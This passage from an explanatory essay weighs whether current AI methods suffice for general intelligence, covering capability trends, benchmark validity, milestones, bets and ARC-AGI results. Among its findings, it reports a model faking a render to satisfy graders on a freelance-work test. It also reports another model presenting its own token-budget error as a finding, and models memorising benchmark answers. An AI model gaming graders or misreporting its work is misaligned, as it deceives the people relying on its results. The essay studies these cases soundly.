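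The exact claim in the footnote may still be true, because a correct proof doesn't have to read like a person's writing. But the sceptic offered the figure as a minimum for AI that could help automate research, and that minimum was badly wrong. It assumed that developers would scale only pretraining. The believer suggested that a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts could also learn from that success and move on to harder problems. The sceptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Developers have since made large gains in mathematics and programming in much the way the believer described.

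### Whether a long enough trend covers everything

Even if forecasts that extended capability trends had always been right, that would be evidence that the trends will continue, not that current approaches are sufficient for general intelligence. Showing sufficiency also requires a theory of what time horizon, on which tasks, would amount to general intelligence.

The best reply is that the time horizon needs no such threshold, because it has no upper limit. A working life is about 80,000 hours. A model that could do any task that takes a person that long could do nearly all the intellectual work that one person can. Getting there from 12 hours takes 12.7 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the model would arrive in early 2029 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and at the end of 2032 if it doubled every 196 days.

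A worker who fails half the time is of limited use, but requiring 99% reliability would only delay this result by two to four and a half years if the curve keeps its shape. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon is about 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of about eight doublings.

Models may not need an 80,000-hour horizon to work on very large projects. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that people nearly always divide a project of several years into shorter pieces, so AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage one another and make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Some long tasks, such as a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture, may also be impossible to divide.

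The reply is weakest on the word "any", because a horizon covers only the kinds of task in the test, and METR's are mostly software tasks with clear goals. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons keep growing in every field, a defender of the reply can treat these differences as another delay, since a field that is 1,000 times behind needs only ten more doublings. But METR has mostly measured fields where scoring is easy, which are also where reinforcement learning works best. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for choosing a research direction or running a school.

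The reply therefore still relies on a linking theory, namely that the time a person needs is a good guide to difficulty for AI in every kind of work. Fithian's results show that this relationship is uneven even among METR's own tasks. It may also not hold for long projects in which people spend most of their time learning. Someone who works on an unfamiliar problem for five years gains new skills, while a model with fixed weights can only use its notes. None of the tasks in METR's January 2026 set takes longer than 30 hours, and timing people on a five-year task would take five years.

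## Whether test scores measure general ability

Rising test scores are evidence of progress towards general intelligence only if the tests measure general ability. Psychologists have long faced this problem, because intelligence and anxiety, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) assesses AI tests with two checks that date back to the 1950s. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the models that do best on one set of mathematics problems do no better than others on a second set, at least one of the sets must be measuring something other than mathematical ability.

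Few test makers check thoroughly whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53% offered any evidence of this property, called construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. One of the review's examples is benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

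### How a score can rise without the ability

*Contamination* means that a model has seen test questions or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, a model has to write a fix that passes tests hidden from it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked three leading models for memorised answers. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the official fix. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained memorised information about when the project had introduced that setting.

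The same audit found that scores could also be too low. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct fixes, in 59% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those 82 were impossible to pass without having seen them before, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%, and a higher score would suggest memorization rather than skill.

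Developers can also train or choose a model to suit a particular test. On the website LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, and it took second place. The version Meta released to the public later ranked about 32nd. Researchers who studied the site found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions there before the launch. Picking the best of 27 raises a score even without tuning. If all the versions were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

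A model can also satisfy the grader with a shortcut instead of doing the work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and asks people whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room and then faked an attractive picture with an image generator. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice that the picture was faked.

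The Center also tried using an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Performance would have appeared to rise more than fivefold under the AI judge, when it had roughly doubled.

Finally, test makers often choose tasks because they are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to looking for your keys under a streetlight, where the light is good, instead of where you dropped them. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

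SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, shows how flawed tasks can make scores misleading. Its makers collected tasks automatically from software projects that already had tests. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones.

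### Skill and the ability to learn

Even a perfect test of skill would not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, the efficiency of learning new skills. Leaving out some details, he scores a system by averaging

w × D / (P + E)

over a range of tasks. Here w is the value of reaching a given level of skill, and D is the share of the solution that the system had to work out for itself because its practice didn't supply it. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant information it gained from practice.

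Suppose two systems both score 80% on a bookkeeping exam. System A practised on thousands of past questions, many almost identical to the ones in the exam. System B read a textbook and tried a few dozen. On an arbitrary scale, let P be 10 for both, and let E be 90 for A and 10 for B. D is 0.2 for A, which had seen most of the answers in some form, and 0.8 for B. If w is 1, A's score is 0.2/100, or 0.002, and B's is 0.8/20, or 0.04. B is 20 times as intelligent by Chollet's measure, although their exam scores were the same. If the government changed the tax rules, B would need far less new practice than A.

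An employer who can afford to train A again for each new job may not care about this difference. Chollet's measure is also hard to calculate. Counting pretraining as knowledge a model starts with, as Amodei's comparison with evolution suggests, doesn't improve the model's score, because P and E both count against it. A human genome contains less than a gigabyte of data, thousands of times less than the text used to train a leading model. Defenders of current approaches can answer that only information relevant to the task counts, and most of that text has nothing to do with bookkeeping. Nobody can settle this exactly, because Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no computer can find in every case.

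Researchers can still measure how much a system improves with practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence that the models learned from experience. The result supports critics who point to models' fixed weights and poor memory, but it comes from one game and from models that have since been replaced.

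### Tests compared with work

If test scores measured useful ability well, they would predict how models perform at work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checked this for SWE-bench Verified. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 fixes written by AI and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. It didn't tell them who or what had written each fix.

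The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and others did not solve the original problem.

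METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually get comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The data don't show whether the gap is growing. Automated test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' ratings, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a growing or shrinking gap.

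Epoch AI looked at a wider range of work by testing models on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger study that followed in October. Models had to find the background information they needed, use tools and produce finished work in five categories, including graphic design and research planning. Graders marked each result against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

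Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the jobs. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, an error serious enough that an employee would have had to redo the work.

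*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compared six newer models, again with people marking the work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

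The 17-point gap is good evidence that the index misses something that matters in these jobs. The finding that no model passed any task is less informative than it seems, because it partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt.

The ranking also depends on whose work the test includes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three realistic tests, including the Remote Labor Index, and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they warn that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are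 clearly defined and mostly self-contained.

### One capacity or many abilities

People who agree on these scores can still disagree about what they mean. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of this disagreement to two ideas of intelligence. *Realists* think it is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while *pluralists* think it is many separate abilities, each suited to certain surroundings. Desert ants, for instance, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest, and pluralists see no point in asking how intelligent it is in general.

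When newer models improve on many tests at once, realists see a general capacity growing, while pluralists see developers succeeding at the tests they chose. Realists also tend to expect more data or better engineering to fix a model's failures, which pluralists tend to see as signs of a basic mismatch. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that large models cover a huge range of tasks but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) is closer to the realists. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he considers the model "almost" AGI for work on a computer, though it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

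A common statistical model makes the difference precise. It splits a system's score on test j into

x_j = λ_j g + s_j + e_j,

where g is general ability, λ_j is how much the test depends on it, s_j is skill specific to that test, and e_j is random error. If g matters a lot, systems that do well on one test should do well on others, and AI models mostly do.

But scores can rise and fall together even if g does not exist, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Developers also improve many skills at once in a new model, which strengthens the correlation. Both sides would therefore expect success on many tests.

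If training raises general ability (g), scores should also rise on tasks that nobody trained the model to do. If it raises only the specific skills trained, scores on those tasks should barely change unless the new task resembles an old one.

The Remote Labor Index gives some support to the realists. When the index was released, the best model completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Less than a year later, the best model completed 15.8%. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, and developers are unlikely to have trained models on all these kinds of work as heavily as on programming. But some of the improvement came from a better setup, in which a second AI agent criticised the work and the first one revised it.

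The same projects also support the pluralists. In minutes, models could finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Models were no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from these projects. A realist could blame some of the failures on poor audio processing or clumsy use of software, but would then need to predict that scores will rise sharply once developers fix those faults.

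Evidence from mathematics and board games is also mixed. The disproofs of the unit distance conjecture went beyond anything in the training data, but models get a great deal of practice in mathematics. Models probably had little practice at Earthborne Rangers, and they hardly improved from one game to the next. Neither view, in its strict form, fits all of this evidence. It would be hard to explain why one model can do so many kinds of work if it had only separate skills, and a single general capacity should have helped models more with an unfamiliar game.

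### Gaps that close and gaps that last

Optimists can reply that gaps between AI and people keep narrowing once researchers start measuring them. The best result on freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making task it removed from its study. If Epoch scored the October and November results the same way, Anthropic's best model also went from 65% to 82% in a few weeks, though OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

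This is a fair point against anyone who treats a current failure as permanent, but the way tests are designed weakens it. Hong and colleagues observe that test makers often set the difficulty to suit the latest models. Models will probably soon do well on a test that is hard but nearly within their reach, whether or not they are becoming more general. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years of the benchmarks' release. The critics' argument also has a weakness, since they can always name a new gap after the old one closes.

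Both sides could avoid these problems by testing every new generation of models on fresh tasks that developers have never seen. Here are two hypothetical sets of results:

| Model generation | Public test | Fresh tasks if the gap closes | Fresh tasks if the gap lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 85% | 62% | 21% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% | 23% |

The last column would be strong evidence of a lasting gap if the fresh tasks were equally hard each time, the graders kept the same standard, and people could do the tasks with the same tools and time. Without that human comparison, flat scores might only mean that the tasks were broken, as many in SWE-bench Verified were.

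Researchers should also look at what happens when developers train a model for the tasks it failed. Suppose its score rises to 90%, but falls back to about 20% on the next set of new tasks, and the model needs just as much training again. Developers would then be teaching models one set of tasks after another without making them better at learning. If each new set took less training than the last, the models would be becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

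A shrinking difference in percentage points can also be misleading, because no score can go above 100%. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 99% on familiar tasks and from 80% to 90% on fresh ones. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the model goes from failing twice as often on fresh tasks as on familiar ones to failing ten times as often.

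## Milestones proposed as tests of general intelligence, and their results

A new test is most useful when people agree beforehand on what its result would mean. Researchers, forecasters and critics have tried to reach such agreement by naming *milestones*, achievements whose arrival or absence by some date would count for or against a claim about AI. AI systems have reached several, sometimes decades before most experts expected, but people still disagree about what that implies for general intelligence.

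### What makes a milestone a fair test

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had written down his guess in advance and nobody could dispute the result of the match, but he had overlooked that a program could win with a special-purpose method, very fast search.

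A milestone is a fair test if its author writes down the exact terms and a date before any system comes close, and if someone with no stake in the outcome judges the result. It should also be hard to pass with a program built for that one task. One side of the dispute should expect a pass and the other a failure, because a result both sides expect can't favour either. Few well-known milestones meet all these conditions.

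### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed the best-known milestone in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a test close to this one in 2025. Erika Johnson reports for the university that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they identified the real person 27% of the time. GPT-4.5 therefore passed by Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he predicted.

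GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that role it fooled judges 36% of the time, which would still have met Turing's standard. ELIZA, a 1960s program that has almost no knowledge and mostly turns a person's statements back into questions, fooled them 23% of the time, so five minutes of small talk is a weak test of intelligence.

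In 2002, with $20,000 at stake, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It also has to rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem. Two hours is long enough for a judge to teach a candidate a new game, or return to something it said an hour earlier. The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the bet, which has three years left.

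The forecasting site Metaculus combines several tests so that a narrow program can't pass. Its question about "weakly general" AI asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on sentences like Bar-Hillel's, which depend on everyday knowledge;
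- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A second question, about stronger AI, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine and can send pictures and sound. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, answer 90% of the questions in a large academic test (with at least 75% in every subject), and solve 90% of a set of programming interview problems.

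Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for questions like these have fallen from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. But some of the wording is now out of date. GPT-4 reached the required SAT score in 2023, but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten old exams, which the criteria don't allow. In the academic test, reviewers found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked, so even a perfect expert might not reach 75% in that subject. A strict judge could therefore fail a generally intelligent system because of flaws in the tests.

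### Kitchens and cars

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a physical test in which a robot must enter an ordinary American home it has never seen, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, work out how to use the machine, and make a cup of coffee. A special-purpose coffee robot would fail because every kitchen is different.

In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot using a coffee machine after ten hours of training on videos of people doing it. Wozniak's test is much harder because the robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence came closer with a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. Wozniak set no date, judge or required success rate, so companies and critics could easily disagree about whether a particular demonstration passed.

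On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored it every January since. Many of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. He expected that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be demonstrated in a laboratory before 2026 or become an affordable product before 2035. He gave 2048 as the earliest date for a robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog.

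Brooks's record is good on robots and mixed elsewhere. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted this as correct, citing large language models, although they are a form of deep learning. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened a service much like this to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, but Brooks objects that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck. Both cases show why someone other than the forecaster should judge the results.

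### Wagers between optimists and sceptics

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who worry about the dangers of AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by 2025. In the terms Christiano published in February 2022, he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem by then.

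At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's own graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both systems solved five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. The gold-level scores favoured Yudkowsky's forecast, while the failure on the sixth problem was consistent with the low odds Christiano had given for solving the hardest one. In 2024 DeepMind had reached silver level with programs built for mathematics, one of which took up to three days on a problem. The 2025 systems were language models that wrote ordinary prose proofs within the contest's time limit, which makes it less likely that their scores came from special-purpose programs.

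Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of AI transforming the economy by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. He would also give Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability. But they were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and neither doubted that machines could eventually surpass people, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether current approaches are sufficient for general intelligence.

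Marcus made that question the subject of a bet in 2022, after Elon Musk predicted general intelligence by 2029. He offered Musk $100,000 and listed things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
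- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of these. Musk didn't reply. The list is varied enough that no single narrow program could pass, but Marcus didn't specify how many films or proofs a system had to handle, or how often it could be wrong.

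In December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The expected donations are equal if Brundage has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%. The two men will judge the result themselves. Here is a provisional score for each task on the evidence up to December 2026:

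| Task | Provisional score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, without inventing anything | Unclear | Models can process a whole film, but the bet requires understanding throughout and no invented details |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met | Leading models can read a whole novel at once and discuss its characters' motives |
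| Write engaging short biographies without obvious fabrications | Probably met | Models can now look up and check each statement, though some errors remain |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Partly met | Models solve unfamiliar puzzle games but hardly improved at Earthborne Rangers |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met | Models can check each case in a database, but courts still catch lawyers filing invented ones |
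| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Not shown | Models write programs of this length, but "bug-free" is a standard few human teams meet |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown | There is no widely accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown | There is no widely accepted example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed | AI has produced historic proofs, but proving a known conjecture may not shift a paradigm |
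| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably met | AI has written machine-checked proofs millions of lines long |

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If it doesn't produce the books and screenplays in time, it must complete all the others, including writing bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The outcome may then depend more on how strictly the two men interpret "bug-free" and "paradigm-shifting" than on what AI can do.

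### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's maintainers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions a proof by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That proof covers fluids under an outside force.

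This kind of result came much earlier than most AI researchers had expected. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind within about 27 years. Marcus's doubts about converting proofs into checkable form already look wrong, three years before his deadline. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) stated in the spring that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. The foundation can reply that a proof of an old conjecture is not that kind of innovation, but few people would have called the Riemann hypothesis a minor problem beforehand.

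The Riemann hypothesis meets most of the conditions for a fair test. Bernhard Riemann stated it long before computers existed, a machine can check the proof, and there is no known shortcut to finding one. The problem had no deadline, but the survey supplied an expected date. Alpöge chose and guided the approach before, in his words, Claude "far outpaced" him, so the proof doesn't show that AI could have done it alone. The repeated disproofs of the unit distance conjecture are better evidence of what AI can do alone.

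These results are very strong evidence for continuation. They are weaker evidence about sufficiency, because practice with automatic checking works best in mathematics, and LeCun had already granted that language models excel there. The proofs are also evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what people have already written.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. They are the most closely watched milestones in the dispute because their makers doubted that scaling alone would pass them. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests, described its first $1 million contest as an experiment to find out whether AGI needed new ideas.

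Version 1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds on one from version 2.

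Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what would count as winning and plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has at least six levels that build on earlier ones. The score depends on the number of actions the player takes, so a program that tries everything does badly even if it wins.

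*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as matching people's efficiency on games the system has never seen, averaged over all the private games. It also claims that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each game on a single attempt, not that a typical person beats all of them.

Scores rose faster on each new version:

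| Version | Early AI score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (OpenAI's o3) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | under 1% | 81.2% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |

For years, larger language models made little difference on version 1 of ARC-AGI. Chollet observed that even GPT-4.5, a very large model, reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder. Scores rose when models began to reason at length before each answer, and o3 reached about 87.5% in December 2024. Chollet then introduced version 2, on which o3 scored 3%. In December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% on version 2, according to ARC Prize, whose website still carried the line "New ideas still needed". By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

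Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in remarks quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread. As evidence of such practice, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Google's Gemini 3 worked on version 2, its reasoning used the same number-to-colour code as ARC's files, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

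Version 3 was supposed to make such practice less useful, because its private games differ more from the public ones. At first the leading models did badly, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

In July OpenAI argued that the test setup was partly to blame. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, yet scored 7.8% on these games. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and kept only the notes it wrote. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material when the record grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that these two changes tripled the scores. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that using one standard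 setup for all companies keeps comparisons fair.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, the best result so far, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on the adapted one.

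*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the higher score to the surrounding software (the harness). The adapted setup gives the model a better memory of its own thinking but no information about the games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted score is the fairer comparison with people. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and it shows that these models still depend heavily on how engineers manage their memory. ARC Prize now reports both, and believes a future AGI should be able to pass on the standard setup.

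The efficiency result was more surprising, because ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that won the games would need many more actions than people. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize reported that its prediction had failed and called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

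ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the score was impressive but did not prove AGI. He also felt vindicated, because Astra's notes described each game in compact symbols and rules, much as neuro-symbolic researchers had said an intelligent system should. Supporters of scaling can answer that nobody built those symbols into the model, and that it learned to write them through the training Marcus had doubted.

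A system can also do well on these tests through a great deal of special engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system built on a free Chinese model. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system scored 87% on version 2 and 76% on version 3 on the public leaderboards, without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design choices, not to any one idea. Such a score partly reflects the intelligence of the engineers, who knew what kind of test the system would face.

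The contest was meant to test whether AGI needed new ideas, and the answer depends on what counts as new. Chollet (2025) argued in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Models that don't reason before answering were still doing poorly on version 1 in early 2026, which supports him. But the methods that passed all three versions were reinforcement learning, long reasoning and better handling of context, which most companies now consider part of current approaches.

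### Five predictions with failure conditions

In July 2026 a lawyer in New Delhi published a sceptical case that specifies what would refute it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that general intelligence has many separate requirements, including a connection between words and things, a body, and the ability to take part in institutions. Progress on one should not bring progress on the others, so scaling by itself cannot be enough. Bakshi makes five predictions:

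1. Progress in connecting words to things will not carry over to reasoning about causes. The prediction fails if scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year.
2. The ability to pass on culture and the ability to work within institutions will rise together more closely than either does with causal reasoning. It fails if causal reasoning is as closely related to the first ability as the second is, across at least ten models.
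3. No single advance will bring similar gains in physical and abstract tasks within one generation of models. It fails if one model gains on both, within a factor of two, without special training for either.
4. Systems trained with incentives that reward honest cooperation will coordinate better than similar systems trained without them. It fails if ordinary training does as well in at least five repeated evaluations.
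5. No single innovation will bring large gains on several requirements at once. It fails if one does so on at least three requirements of different kinds, and two independent groups review the result.

This is more than most critics offer, but some of the conditions would not test the theory well. Newer models tend to improve on most tests together, so the first prediction could fail even if neither ability helped the other. Ten models are also too few to test the second prediction. If the true correlation were 0.7, a sample of ten would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92. That range covers most positive correlations, so the prediction could fail through noise alone.

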